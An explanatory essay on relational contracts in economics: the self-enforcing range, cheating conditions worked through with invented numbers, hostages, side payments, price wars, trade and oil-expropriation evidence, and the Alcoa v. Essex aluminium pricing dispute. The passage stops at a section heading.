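# The self-enforcing range of relational contracts, and the shocks that push parties outside it

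## When a deal that no court enforces holds

A relational contract is an agreement that the parties keep because they value their future relationship, not because a court would enforce it. Economists have mostly studied such agreements between and within firms. For example, a supplier ships good parts even though the buyer would struggle to prove in court that bad ones were bad, and an employer pays a fair bonus that no clause defines. The same reasoning applies to governments, since a court can seldom compel them to keep an agreement, and therefore to any plan for several states to own an advanced AI project together. In all these settings, the agreement lasts only while each party does better by keeping it than by breaking it. In *Why Hold-Ups Occur*, the economist Benjamin Klein (1996) called the circumstances in which this is true the self-enforcing range, and explained breakdowns as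 the result of changes in market conditions large enough to push a relationship outside it.

Some economists call relational contracts "self-enforcing" or "implicit" contracts. Gil and Zanarone point out that many legal scholars use "relational contract" more broadly, for any contract that governs a long relationship, including contracts that courts enforce. The idea of a self-enforcing range applies to the narrower, economic sense.

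These agreements are common in ordinary purchasing. *Relational Incentive Contracts* (Malcomson, 2010) describes what Stewart Macaulay found among American businesses in the early 1960s. A factory orders parts on a printed form with its own terms on the back. The supplier acknowledges the order on its own form, with different terms, and nobody tries to reconcile the two. The companies' lawyers worried about this, but one purchasing agent told Macaulay, "One doesn't run to lawyers if he wants to stay in business." The agents expected to work something out because the two firms did so much business together.

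A tighter contract would often not help. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) explain in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* that the parties to a formal contract have to specify in advance terms that an outsider can later verify. A relational contract can rest on things that only the two parties can see, or that would cost too much to spell out beforehand, but as a result nobody else will enforce it.

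### The condition for one party

In an example with invented numbers, the supplier earns 10 a month by shipping the parts it promised. If it ships cheap, substandard parts at the full price, it earns 20 that month, but the buyer then stops ordering and the supplier earns 6 a month from other customers. It values income next month at 0.8 times the same income this month.

Call these four numbers C (the payoff from cooperating), D (the payoff in the period of cheating), O (the outside option, what the party would get per period if the relationship ended) and d (the discount factor, the weight on next period's payoff). Honest supply forever is worth 10 + 8 + 6.4 and so on, which adds up to 50. Cheating is worth 20 now plus 6 a month from next month, which comes to 20 + 24 = 44. The supplier stays honest. Rearranged, the comparison becomes a general condition. A party keeps the agreement if

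D − C ≤ (d / (1 − d)) × (C − O)

The left side is the temptation, what the party gains at once by cheating instead of cooperating. The right side is the relationship value, the discounted future gain from continuing the relationship rather than taking the outside option. The factor d/(1 − d) is today's value of receiving one unit every period, starting next period. It equals 4 when d is 0.8, so the supplier weighs a temptation of 10 against a relationship value of 4 × 4 = 16.

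*A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Lester Telser, 1980) gives the basic rule that each party decides for itself whether to continue, and leaves exactly when it would gain more by stopping now than the present value of what it can expect to earn by carrying on. In a later chapter with the same title, Telser (1987) adds that each side also judges for itself whether there has been a violation, and that the injured side can only respond by ending the agreement. He opens the chapter with a passage from Machiavelli on the prudent ruler, who need not keep a promise once the reasons for it have gone.

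A monthly discount factor (d) of 0.8 corresponds to an interest rate of 25% a month, which would be very high if it reflected only impatience. Gibbons and Henderson (2012), in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities*, write the same condition with an interest rate in place of d, and their rate also includes the probability that the relationship will end for some unrelated reason. A supplier who cares about next month exactly as much as this one, but sees a one-in-five chance each month that the buyer will close down, has a d of 0.8. In the example, the deal survives any rate up to 40% a month.

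The end date also has to be uncertain. If both sides know that June is the last month, the supplier has no future business to protect in June and will cheat. The buyer foresees this, so the supplier gains nothing by behaving well in May either, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier month. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, notes that Telser therefore had to assume a sequence of trades whose final date nobody knows.

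If the supplier's other customers become more attractive, O rises while everything else stays the same. At O = 7.5, the relationship value falls to 4 × 2.5 = 10, which equals the temptation, and at any higher O the deal breaks. This happens even while cooperation pays more per month than the alternative. At O = 8, for example, cooperation pays 10 a month and the alternative pays 8. The supplier would get 50 by staying honest and 40 by leaving without cheating, but it would get 20 + 32 = 52 by cheating first and then leaving.

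A party can leave a deal that is better than its alternative. This can happen once the alternative is good enough that the loss of the deal no longer outweighs the gain from one round of cheating. In the example, that point is 7.5, well short of 10. Checking whether each member is still better off inside an agreement is therefore too weak a test. Malcomson uses separate conditions for whether a party would rather continue than quit and whether it would rather perform than cheat.

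A better outside option can also make the supplier poorer. If the buyer can see that the supplier's outside option has risen to 8, it will expect bad parts and stop ordering, and the supplier will earn 8 a month instead of 10. Baker and colleagues find the same effect in their model of employment inside a firm, where merely having a mediocre open market to fall back on can make every desirable informal agreement unworkable.

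Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, added that a firm will deliver the high quality it promises only if it has a profit to lose. This holds even under assumptions that favour honesty: one cheated customer informs all the others, at no cost, and nobody forgets. At the perfectly competitive price a firm only covers its costs, including what its owner and equipment could earn elsewhere. C then equals O, the right side of the condition is zero, and any temptation is enough to make the firm cheat. Customers who want quality must therefore pay a premium, and the stream of future premiums has to be worth more than the gain from cheating once. Such a premium usually exists. At an interest rate of 5%, Klein and Leffler calculate, some price will keep the firm honest as long as cheating would not lead it to increase its output by more than twenty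 times what it would sell honestly. They credit Adam Smith with a version of the idea, in his remark that goldsmiths and jewellers earn high wages because customers trust them with precious materials.

The condition also assumes that the buyer notices every bad shipment. Malcomson allows for imperfect inspection by dividing the cost of performing by the probability of detection. With the same correction here, if the buyer catches only half of the bad shipments, the supplier's temptation rises from 10 to 20. That is more than 16, so the deal fails even though no payoff has changed.

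### Hostages

A party whose promise is too weak can put something extra at risk. A hostage is a thing of value that a party forfeits if it breaks the agreement: a deposit, a child at a foreign court, an ownership stake. Write K for what the party would lose, and the condition becomes

D − C ≤ (d / (1 − d)) × (C − O) + K

With a hostage of K = 6, the supplier stays honest until its outside option reaches 9, compared with 7.5 without the hostage. At 9, 4 × 1 + 6 equals the temptation of 10.

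In *Credible Commitments*, Oliver Williamson (1983) brought this device into the economics of ordinary trade and argued that credible commitments appear mainly where parties make irreversible, specialised investments. The model in Williamson's later book shows that a party can gain by volunteering a hostage, which makes its own exit more expensive. Suppose a supplier must spend 10 on tooling that fits only one buyer, and then 30 to make the product. The buyer may cancel once it learns what the product is worth to it, which is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 100. With no penalty for cancelling, the supplier breaks even at a price of 50, and the buyer takes delivery half the time. If the buyer forfeits 10 to the supplier whenever it cancels, the break-even price falls to 40. The buyer now accepts whenever the product is worth more than 30, its actual cost of production, and its average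 gain after forfeits rises from 12.5 to 14.5.

The weakness of that arrangement is that the supplier likes having the 10, so it may provoke a cancellation or find a technicality to keep it. David Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* illustrates this with a contract for rice. A buyer who pays a deposit to show that he will accept delivery gives the seller a reason to keep the deposit and sell the rice to someone else. Leaving his eldest son as the seller's guest works better, because the son is precious to the buyer and no use to the seller. Similarly, Williamson's king, asked for one of two daughters he cherishes equally, does well to send the ugly one, because her holder will be less tempted to keep her. A hostage with value to the holder compensates the holder for a breach, but it also tempts the holder to bring one about.

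A hostage deters its giver only through the loss the giver expects when tempted to break the deal. Friedman tells how John Marshall held Newbury Castle against King Stephen in the English civil war of the twelfth century. Marshall won a three-day truce by promising to surrender if no relief came and handing over a son, William, as security. He then used the time to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, Marshall answered that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen had overestimated what the hostage was worth to Marshall. He was also unwilling to harm William, and a hostage is a weak deterrent if the holder will not carry out the threat, even when the giver loves it. If the supplier in the example sees only an even chance of losing its 6, K is effectively 3, and the limit on O falls from 9 to 8.25.

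A less obvious failure happens when the event that creates the temptation also reduces the hostage's value. Suppose the supplier's hostage is a share, worth 6, in a workshop it co-owns with the buyer. A new production process lifts the supplier's outside option to 8. If the share keeps its value, the right side is 4 × 2 + 6 = 14, above the temptation of 10, and the deal holds. But if the new process makes the workshop nearly obsolete, the share may be worth only 1. The right side is then 9, and the supplier leaves. This can happen even if both parties valued the share correctly when the supplier posted it. An ownership stake is especially exposed to this risk because its value depends on the prospects of the venture the owner is thinking of abandoning.

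### The range, and what holds a party inside it

The self-enforcing range is the set of circumstances in which the condition holds for every party. If only one number changes at a time, the condition holds for the supplier without a hostage until its outside option rises above 7.5, its cheating payoff rises above 26, its cooperation payoff falls below 8.8, or its discount factor falls below about 0.71. Suppose the buyer gains 10 a month from the arrangement, could gain 13 in a month when it takes the parts and refuses to pay in full, and could get 9.5 by dealing with someone else. Its temptation of 3 exceeds its relationship value of 4 × 0.5 = 2, so it will cheat unless the supplier, which has a comfortable margin, passes some of that margin to the buyer as a side payment.

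The same multiplier appears in the theory of bonuses, where it applies to both sides together. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, a 2026 survey, restates Jonathan Levin's result that the gap between the highest and lowest bonus an employer can credibly promise is at most d/(1 − d) times the surplus the two sides produce together beyond what they would produce apart.

Klein used the term "private enforcement capital" for the right side of the condition, which is everything a party stands to lose by breaking the understanding. This capital has two sources.

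One thing that deters cheating is investment specific to the relationship. A press that stamps only one buyer's parts earns the supplier money while the orders continue, but is worth little more than scrap once they stop. The supplier has already spent the purchase price, so the deterrent is the future income it would lose. Parties sometimes create such exposure deliberately. Williamson quotes Klein's earlier proposal that a franchise company should own the land under its outlets and rent it to the operators on short leases. An operator who cheats on quality then has to move out and loses any unrecoverable spending on the site.

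The other source is reputation. Other firms hear of the breach and refuse to deal, or ask for worse terms, which lowers the outside option. In the earlier example, the supplier's other customers would pay it 8 a month, too much for the deal to hold. If word of its cheating would cut that to 7, the relationship value is 12 and the supplier behaves. It is less clear how far one can count on this, because outsiders must be able to tell who broke the agreement, and in many relational contracts even the parties may not be sure. Gibbons and Henderson stress that people need a shared understanding of what counts as cooperating before these payoffs mean much. Their example is the manufacturer Lincoln Electric, whose success rests partly on bonuses that managers and workers consider fair, although no manual could define a fair bonus for a particular worker in a particular year. When one side does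 something unexpected there, outsiders have little basis for judging whether it cheated or misunderstood.

Klein also brought court enforcement back into the analysis. Firms use written terms and private enforcement together, and the two jointly define the self-enforcing range. Private enforcement capital is limited, so the parties choose written terms that economise on it, either by controlling behaviour directly or by shifting capital toward the party that would be tempted to break the deal under likely market conditions. If less likely conditions arise, a party may find it worthwhile to attempt a hold-up, using a gap or flaw in the contract to extract money from a partner whose investments are worth little elsewhere.

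## How a shock breaks an agreement, and when a side payment can save it

A shock is a sudden change in one of the numbers that determine whether a party keeps an agreement: what it could gain by cheating once, what it could earn elsewhere, what it earns by cooperating, or how long it expects the relationship to last. The supplier in the earlier example has a discount factor of 0.8 and weighs a temptation of 10 against a relationship value of 16. How large a shock it can withstand depends heavily on how long the change lasts.

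| What changes | Starting value | Limit if the change is permanent | Limit if it lasts one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from cheating (D) | 20 | 26 | 26 |
| Outside option (O) | 6 | 7.5 | 13.5 |
| Payoff from cooperating (C) | 10 | 8.8 | 4 |
| Chance that the relationship ends | 0 | 10.7% every month | 37.5% in one month |

The one-month figures for the outside option and the chance of ending are for next month, the first month in which they matter to a supplier that cheats now.

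A one-month rise in the payoff from cheating is as dangerous as a permanent one, because that payoff counts only in the month when a party cheats. The outside option counts in every month afterwards, so a brief rise in it matters little. Suppose the amount the supplier could earn elsewhere rises from 6 to 9 a month. If the rise is permanent, the relationship value falls to 4 and the deal breaks. If the supplier knows that the amount will return to 6 after three months, the relationship value is 10.1 and the deal just holds. If the rise lasts four months, the value is 8.9 and the supplier cheats.

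A lower payoff from cooperating both raises the temptation and reduces the relationship value, so a permanent fall from 10 to below 8.8 ends the deal. But the supplier will accept a single month at 4, even though it could earn more elsewhere, because it expects its payoff to recover.

Most real shocks change several of these numbers together. If a boom doubles every payoff for one month, the temptation rises to 20 while the relationship value stays at 16, so the supplier cheats. If the doubling is permanent, the relationship value also doubles, to 32, and the deal is as safe as before. A boom therefore threatens the deal when people expect it to end. Macchiavello and Morjaria (2023), in *Relational Contracts*, rely on this in their work on flower exports. A small rise in the auction price around Valentine's Day makes it more tempting to sell promised roses to someone else, but it doesn't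 change the relationship value, because everybody knows that prices will return to their seasonal pattern.

### Easing the terms while the temptation lasts

When the temptation to break an agreement rises sharply, parties can sometimes preserve it by asking less of each other for a while. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner 1984, published 1986) showed this for firms that collude on price without an enforceable agreement. In the simplest version of the model, several identical firms observe the state of demand and then set their prices. Demand in one period does not help predict demand in the next. If all the firms charge the monopoly price, they share the monopoly profit equally. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole market for one period, but afterward all the firms price at cost forever and earn no profit.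 The gain from undercutting rises with current demand, while the punishment stays the same because it depends only on average future demand. Above some level of demand, the firms can no longer sustain the monopoly price.

A cartel can sometimes survive a boom by lowering its price, as an invented example with two firms shows. At the monopoly price, each firm earns 10 in an ordinary month and could earn 30 in a boom, and one month in three is a boom. Their discount factor is 0.6, so future profits are worth 1.5 times the average monthly profit today. At the full boom price, a firm would gain another 30 by undercutting, which is too much for future profits to deter. The most profitable price the firms can sustain in a boom earns each of them 20, a third less than the full boom profit. Each firm's average profit is then 13.3 a month, which makes its future profits worth 20 today, just enough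 to deter an undercutting gain of 20.

If the firms could not adjust the price and had to choose between full collusion and full competition, they would earn nothing in booms. Their average profit would fall to 6.7 a month and their future profits would be worth only 10, so collusion would barely hold even in ordinary months. Rotemberg and Saloner note that an all-or-nothing arrangement brings in less profit over time, so the firms have less to lose and can collude in fewer states of demand.

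The theory predicts price wars when demand is high, whereas economists of the time commonly believed that they break out in recessions. The evidence for the theory is suggestive. Between 1947 and 1981, real cement prices grew roughly half a point to one point more slowly for each extra percentage point of growth in American national output. In cars, Timothy Bresnahan had found that competitive pricing best explained 1955, when production jumped by 45%, and that collusive pricing best explained the years just before and after. Rotemberg and Saloner also looked at the railway cartel between Chicago and New York in the 1880s. Its worst price wars came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, when the railways carried over 5 million bushels of grain a year, against about 4 million or less in the other years. But low prices would also have drawn grain onto the railways. The closing of the competing lake route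 is better evidence, because it depended on the weather and not on what the railways charged. The lakes were shut for 58 to 69 days of the season in the war years, and for only 35 to 50 days in three of the four others. The exception is 1883, when they were shut for 58 days and there was no price war.

Governments face the same problem with tariffs. A large importing country can gain from a tariff because it pushes down the price that foreign sellers receive, and the gain is larger when the country imports more. In *A Theory of Managed Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger 1988, journal version 1990), two countries keep trade taxes low because each expects permanently high ones if it cheats. They can sustain free trade up to a certain volume of trade. Beyond that volume, both raise their taxes together, and by more the further trade exceeds it. The higher taxes shrink trade, which reduces what a country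 could gain by cheating. Both countries are worse off in that period than they would be under free trade, but the agreement survives. Bagwell and Staiger suggest this explains why industrialised countries cut ordinary tariffs steeply after the Second World War but also negotiated special limits on trade in particular sectors.

Bown and Crowley (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Trade Agreements*, tested the idea on American tariff increases against 49 countries between 1997 and 2006, using the antidumping and safeguard tariffs that World Trade Organization rules allow as exceptions. When recent growth in imports from a country was one standard deviation higher, an antidumping tariff was 35% more likely. A surge in imports also gives domestic producers a reason to lobby for protection, so this result alone is weak evidence for the theory. Two other predictions are more specific to the theory. A country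 can gain more from a tariff on goods whose buyers and sellers respond little to price, and a one-standard-deviation move in that direction made a tariff 88% more likely. Where trade is usually volatile, the countries have more to gain from future cooperation and can tolerate a larger surge. A one-standard-deviation increase in this volatility made a tariff 76% less likely. These results held up when Bown and Crowley added measures of industry concentration, employment and inventories, which earlier researchers had used to capture political pressure. They had to assume that surges are temporary and that any retaliation stays within the sector concerned.

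Oil companies and host governments have often failed to find terms that would last through an oil price boom. In *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector* (2011), Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin studied nationalisations of foreign-owned oil companies worldwide from 1960 to 2006. An earlier version, summarised on VoxEU, covered 73 nationalisations up to 2002. The study compared each country with itself at different times by controlling for fixed differences between countries. Governments were more likely to nationalise when the oil price was high relative to its long-run trend and when institutions were weak, as measured by constraints on the executive and level of democracy. In the study's model, a high price raises the immediate gain from seizing a field, while the losses from removing a more efficient operator come later. Most of the seizures took place in the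 1970s, when governments could also learn from one another's success, so it is hard to say how much the price alone explains.

### Side payments and the pooled condition

A lasting rise in one party's outside option calls for a different remedy, because there is no better month to wait for. The other party can pay it to stay. Give the supplier a new buyer, who earns 10 a month from the arrangement, 16 in a month when it cheats, and 4 a month elsewhere. The buyer's temptation is 6 and its relationship value is 4 × 6 = 24, so it has plenty to spare. Let it pay the supplier an amount s at the end of each month in which both of them cooperated. A party that cheats ends the relationship, and no payment changes hands that month. The two conditions become

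Supplier: 20 − (10 + s) ≤ 4 × (10 + s − O)

Buyer: 16 − (10 − s) ≤ 4 × (10 − s − 4)

The payment makes the supplier's condition easier to meet because it raises both what the supplier would forgo this month by cheating and what it would lose later. It lowers both amounts for the buyer, which makes the buyer's condition harder to meet.

Until the supplier's outside option reaches 7.5, the old terms hold without any payment. At 9, the supplier needs at least 1.2 a month to stay honest, and the buyer can pay up to 3.6 before it would rather cheat. Any payment in that range saves the deal. Each further rise of 1 in the outside option adds 0.8 to what the supplier needs, while the buyer's maximum stays at 3.6. The two amounts are equal when the outside option is 12, and above that no payment keeps both parties honest. Yet they still produce 20 a month together, which is more than they would earn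 apart until the outside option reaches 16. At 14, for example, the breakdown costs them a combined 2 a month.

Adding the two conditions makes s disappear, because whatever one party receives the other pays:

(D₁ − C₁) + (D₂ − C₂) ≤ (d / (1 − d)) × (C₁ + C₂ − O₁ − O₂)

In this pooled condition, the left side is the total temptation and the right side is the discounted value of the parties' joint gain from staying together. In the example, the condition is 16 ≤ 4 × (16 − O), so O can be at most 12. How the parties divided the gains before the shock does not matter, and a rise of 1 in the buyer's outside option reduces the joint margin by as much as a rise of 1 in the supplier's.

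The agreed price also cancels out in the flower trade that Macchiavello and Morjaria study. The seller's temptation depends on the gap between the auction price and the agreed price, and the buyer's depends on the agreed price alone, so their sum depends only on the auction price. Macchiavello and Morjaria credit Bentley MacLeod and James Malcomson with showing in 1989 that a condition of this kind is necessary and sufficient for an agreement to be self-enforcing. Levin extended the result in 2003 to relationships in which one side cannot observe the other's effort or a party has private information that changes from period to period.

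The pooled condition shows whether suitable terms exist, but the parties may still fail to agree on them. They have to divide the range between 1.2 and 3.6, which is harder when bargaining power is shifting fast. They also have to trust each other to follow the new terms. Macchiavello and Morjaria point out that people in laboratory experiments cooperate much less than the theory would allow, even when the condition holds. One party may expect the other to cheat, which makes cheating first the sensible response.

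Thomas and Worrall (1988), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, studied how far the terms should move when a firm and a worker can each walk away whenever the market wage makes it worthwhile. For every market wage, there is a range of contract wages that keeps both sides in the relationship. Because the worker dislikes swings in income and the firm does not mind bearing the risk, the best contract leaves the wage unchanged as long as it falls inside the current range. When it falls outside, the wage moves by the smallest amount that brings it back in, so a worker who is about to leave gets a raise just large enough to make staying worthwhile.

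For the supplier and the buyer, this rule sets the payment at zero until O passes 7.5 and raises it to 1.2 when O reaches 9. If O then drops back to 8, the supplier needs only 0.4, but the payment stays at 1.2 because neither party would gain by leaving. A past shock can therefore affect the terms long after the conditions that caused it have gone. The payment falls only if the buyer would otherwise leave. If the buyer's outside option rose from 4 to 7.5, the most it could pay without preferring to leave would be 0.8 a month, and the payment would fall to that.

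The wage model predicts that agreements survive larger shocks than the pooled condition allows. In the版 model described in *Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market* (Thomas and Worrall, 2007), either side may quit at the start of a period, but the firm cannot refuse to pay once the worker has done the work. The contract ends only when no terms would give both sides at least what they could get elsewhere. If the supplier and the buyer could leave but not cheat first, payments would preserve their deal up to O = 16, so every deal lost between O = 12 and O = 16 is lost because the parties can cheat. The evidence in the 2007 survey mainly supports a version of the model in which workers can leave but firms keep their word, which is quite different from an agreement that both parties can leave.

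### Shocks that have not happened yet

Merely expecting a shock can break an agreement. Suppose the supplier is on its original terms, with an outside option of 6 and no side payment, but each month there is a 10% chance that the relationship will end and leave it with that outside option. The supplier now weights next month's gain from cooperation by 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the multiplier falls from 4 to 0.72/0.28, or about 2.6. The relationship value drops from 16 to 10.3, barely more than the temptation of 10. At a 15% chance the relationship value is 8.5, less than the temptation, so the supplier cheats today even though the expected wait for the shock is more than six months.

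The supplier's earnings after the shock don't affect this calculation, as long as they will be the same whether or not it has cheated. Whether a new technology leaves it with 6 a month or 60, a supplier that cheats today loses only the months of cooperation before the technology arrives. A hostage that keeps its value after the shock would change this, as would a reputation that carries over to the new market.

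A shock that will end cooperation does more harm to an agreement if its date is known than if it is random. If both parties were certain that the shock would come in exactly two years, the agreement would fail at once, as it does between two firms that know which month of trade will be their last.

A payment from the buyer can also restore the deal here. If the relationship has a 15% chance of ending each month, and the buyer faces the same risk and keeps its outside option of 4, any payment from about 0.5 to 2.2 a month will work. The buyer makes this payment even if the shock never comes. Under the pooled condition, the two parties could cope with a chance of ending of up to 23% a month.

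Fear of a future seizure affects the terms that oil companies offer from the start. A country that depends on oil would like a contract that brings in tax revenue when prices are low, and in return it could let the company keep more of the profit when prices are high. But the government is most tempted to seize the field when prices are high, as a VoxEU column on bilateral investment treaties explains. The company therefore has less reason to offer generous payments when prices are low, and the country gets less insurance even if it never nationalises anything. According to FREE Policy Briefs, oil firms responded by backloading their contracts once expropriation had become a realistic option. Backloading means moving rewards to later dates, so that a government always has something to lose by breaking the deal.

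### Why parties do not always pay to save a deal

The calculations so far assume that the buyer knows what the supplier could earn elsewhere. Suppose the supplier's outside option is either 7, in which case no payment is necessary, or 11, in which case the supplier needs 2.8 a month. A supplier with an outside option of 7 gains by claiming 11. The buyer can pay the 2.8, which leaves it with a total value of 36, or refuse and risk being cheated. If the buyer gets nothing in a month when it is cheated, refusing is worth 50 if the claim is false and 16 if it is true. A buyer who believes there is a two-in-three chance that the supplier is bluffing does better to refuse, since refusing is worth 38.7 on average compared with 36 for paying, even though it carries a one-in-three chance of losing a deal that the payment would have saved.

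A party may also want to make its alternatives look worse than they are. Halac's *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) examines an employer whose outside option the worker cannot see. If the employer has the bargaining power, she wants to understate the option. The worker then thinks the employer has a lot to lose, believes her promise of a large bonus and works hard for it, but she does not pay it. If the worker has the bargaining power, the employer wants to overstate the option to keep a larger share. Both sides can therefore have good reason to doubt what the other says about its alternatives, which makes honest renegotiation difficult.

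Lack of money is a simpler obstacle. A buyer that can spare only 1 a month can save the deal only until O reaches 8.75, even though its gains from cooperation would justify paying 3.6. The pooled condition counts those gains as cash, but if they come as knowledge, security or future sales, the buyer may have nothing to hand over now. It could instead promise to pay more later. Thomas and Worrall note that a firm can sometimes keep a worker on low pay today by offering higher pay in the future, but the worker must then rely on a relationship that is already in doubt.

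Even when the buyer has the money, whether a side payment can save the agreement depends on when it is paid. A lump sum in advance does not deter cheating, however large it is, because the supplier keeps it either way. If the buyer pays at the start of each month, a supplier with an outside option of 9 needs at least 1.5 a month rather than 1.2, since it could take that month's payment and cheat anyway. A yearly bonus fails because it comes too late. At a discount factor of 0.8 a month, the same supplier would have to expect about 65 at the end of the year to stay honest in the first month, but the buyer would then refuse to pay more than about 22, because it would rather lose the relationship. Monthly payments work in this example because each one is smaller than what the buyer would lose by not paying it.

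The obvious remedy for oil nationalisations, having the company pay more tax when the price is high, runs into the same difficulty. In the earlier version of their study, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2008) assume that the company cannot commit to paying high taxes, just as the government cannot commit to leaving the company alone. Writing the higher tax into the contract does not solve the problem. As they explain on VoxEU, a tax tied to a published oil price would keep the company willing to invest, and anyone could verify the price. But the government is a party to the contract and would also have to enforce it, so when the price is high enough, it can collect the tax and then seize the field.

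## Alcoa and Essex: a price formula overtaken by the oil shock

In 1966 Essex, an American maker of copper wire and cable, decided to expand into aluminium. It built its cable plant beside a smelter that Alcoa, one of the big aluminium producers, ran at Warrick, Indiana. There Essex could use the metal while it was still molten, which saved the cost of casting ingots, shipping them and melting them again. But no other smelter could supply the plant with molten metal, so once Essex had paid for it, Alcoa could have demanded a higher price for the metal. Alcoa also competed with Essex in making aluminium wire.

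To guard against this hold-up, the companies signed a contract in December 1967 that set in advance how the price would change. It was to run until the end of 1983, and Essex could extend it to 1988. Teitelbaum (1980), the federal judge who later heard their dispute, set out the terms in *Aluminum Co. of America v. Essex Group, Inc*. Essex bought alumina, the refined ore, and paid Alcoa a fee to smelt it. The fee started at 15 cents a pound. Four cents stayed fixed, five followed an index of construction costs, and three followed Alcoa's hourly labour costs at Warrick. The other three, meant to cover electricity and other non-labour costs, followed the government's Wholesale Price Index for industrial commodities. Essex insisted on capping the fee at 65% of a published aluminium price, but Alcoa did not ask for a floor.

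A published index suited Essex because Alcoa could not influence it. Alcoa hired the economist Alan Greenspan to help design the formula. It also checked that the index had closely tracked its non-labour costs in the past, although the cost figures came from its other smelters, which used a different source of power. Alcoa aimed for a profit of about 4 cents a pound, and based on the past record it could expect between 1 cent in a bad year and 7 cents in a good one.

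### Electricity outruns the index

The formula worked for six years. Then Alcoa's electricity costs soared, which Teitelbaum attributed to OPEC's oil price increases from 1973 and to unexpected spending on pollution control. (The power plant at Warrick burned coal.) The index also rose, but it averaged prices across many products, most of which need far less energy to make than aluminium.

| Year | Price index (1967 = 100) | Alcoa's non-labour costs (1967 = 100) | Alcoa's profit, cents a pound |
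|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 103 | 111 | 5.8 |
| 1973 | 126 | 147 | 4.5 |
| 1974 | 154 | 227 | 2.1 |
| 1975 | 172 | 289 | 0.2 |
| 1976 | 182 | 353 | −0.3 |
| 1977 | 195 | 450 | −4.7 |
| 1978 | 209 | 574 | −10.5 |

By 1978 the indexed part of the fee had risen from 3 cents to about 6.3 cents, while the costs it was meant to cover had risen from about 4 cents to 22.7 cents.

Meanwhile the market price of aluminium rose even faster than Alcoa's costs, and Essex began to resell some of the metal. An Essex employee testified that around June 1979 Essex paid 36.35 cents a pound, including the alumina and its transport, and resold the metal for 73.3 cents. Klein dates these prices to June 1973, which must be a mistake, because the oil embargo came months later and Alcoa was making a comfortable profit that year. At Klein's figure of 75 million pounds a year, the 37-cent gap was worth about $28 million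 a year.

The $75 million often cited in accounts of the case is the least that Teitelbaum expected Alcoa to lose out of pocket over the rest of the contract. He put the loss over the contract's whole life, including the profitable early years, at more than $60 million, and found that Essex would gain an equal windfall. Essex's total advantage was larger than that, because most of the gap in 1979 came from the high market price rather than Alcoa's losses.

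### Klein's illustration

Klein uses the case to illustrate the self-enforcing range with numbers. He supposes that Essex has $5 million of private enforcement capital, that Alcoa has $8 million, and that each dollar of difference between the market price and the contract price is worth $1 million to the party it favours. Either company can cheat without breaking a written promise, by insisting on the contract price after that price has stopped doing what both sides meant it to do. Essex can demand cheap metal when the market price is above the contract price, and Alcoa can demand that Essex keep overpaying when it is below. Each holds back until it would gain more than the capital it would lose. Essex therefore cheats only if the market price is more than $5 above the contract price, and Alcoa only if it is more than $8 below.

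Just outside the range, the hold-up is small. If the market price is $6 above the contract price, Essex would gain $6 million by insisting on the written terms but lose its $5 million of capital, so it would give up its claim for as little as $1 million. At $10 above, it would want at least $5 million, and at $10 below, Alcoa would want at least $2 million. Essex might get more than its minimum if it bargained hard, because at $6 above, Alcoa would rather pay anything up to $6 million than honour the written price.

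Klein compares the two limits to the exercise prices of options. An option to buy at a set price, called the exercise price, is worth using only when the market price is higher, and it then pays a dollar more for each dollar the market price rises. Essex in effect holds such an option with an exercise price $5 above the contract price, and Alcoa in effect holds an option to sell with an exercise price $8 below it. An option is worth more when prices are volatile and when it has longer to run. For the same reason, a volatile market or a long contract makes a hold-up more likely.

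If the gap between the market and contract prices starts at zero and drifts at random, with a standard deviation of $2 over one year, the chance that it is above Essex's limit is 0.6% after one year, 11% after four years and 27% after sixteen, the length of the original Alcoa contract. If the standard deviation is $4, the chance is already 27% after four years. Unlike in real options, the limits can move, narrowing as the contract nears its end and less future business is at stake.

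The written price was meant to protect Essex from a hold-up by Alcoa, but it also made it possible for Essex to hold up Alcoa on a much larger scale.

### Who held up whom?

In a model by the economist Oliver Hart, the other party is to blame. In *Hold-Up, Asset Ownership, and Reference Points*, a buyer and a seller agree on a price before they know the product's value or the cost of making it. Either can later threaten to stop cooperating unless the other accepts a new price. They will agree on one, but the threat sours the relationship. From then on they do only what the contract requires, and they lose part of the gain from trade. Because of this loss, there is a range of contract prices at which neither party makes a threat.

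Suppose the product is worth 20 to the buyer and costs the seller 10 to make, and neither party has any alternative. Suppose also that if the relationship sours, a fifth of the gain is lost and the parties split the rest equally. Then any price between 14 and 16 is safe. If the cost rises to 14, the safe range becomes 16.4 to 17.6, and a seller stuck with a contract price of 15 will demand more. An index that raises the price to 17 would prevent the quarrel, but Alcoa's was like one that raises it only to 15.5, which is still below the safe range.

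In this model the party hurt by the old price, which here would be Alcoa, commits the hold-up. For Klein it is Essex, the party the old price favours. The disagreement depends on what the parties had agreed to. If they had agreed to accept whatever the formula produced, Alcoa was trying to escape a bad bargain. But if they had agreed that Alcoa would earn a modest, fairly steady profit, and chose the formula to achieve that, Essex was exploiting a flaw in the formula.

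The companies' behaviour fits Klein's account fairly well. They tried for several years to fix the problem themselves. In July 1975 Krome George, Alcoa's chief executive, met Paul O'Malley, the president of Essex, in a hangar at Fort Wayne and proposed replacing the index with Alcoa's actual costs. The two men finished the conversation alone. George testified that O'Malley had agreed, and O'Malley testified that he had only promised to think about it. Teitelbaum believed both of them and concluded there had been no agreement. O'Malley was not obliged to discuss the price but did so to maintain a good working relationship.

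Essex also made a kind of side payment, a temporary surcharge that came to about $3 million in total. It paid Alcoa about 1.4 cents a pound extra in 1976 and 2 cents in 1977, but only half a cent in 1978, when Alcoa's losses more than doubled. One would expect Essex to become less generous as the written price became more valuable to it, but the surcharge may simply have lapsed when Alcoa sued, around the middle of 1978. Alcoa believed it had the right to deliver up to 15% less than Essex ordered, which would have saved it several million dollars, but it did not use this right until 1979 because it still hoped for a friendly settlement.

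### The judge rewrites the price

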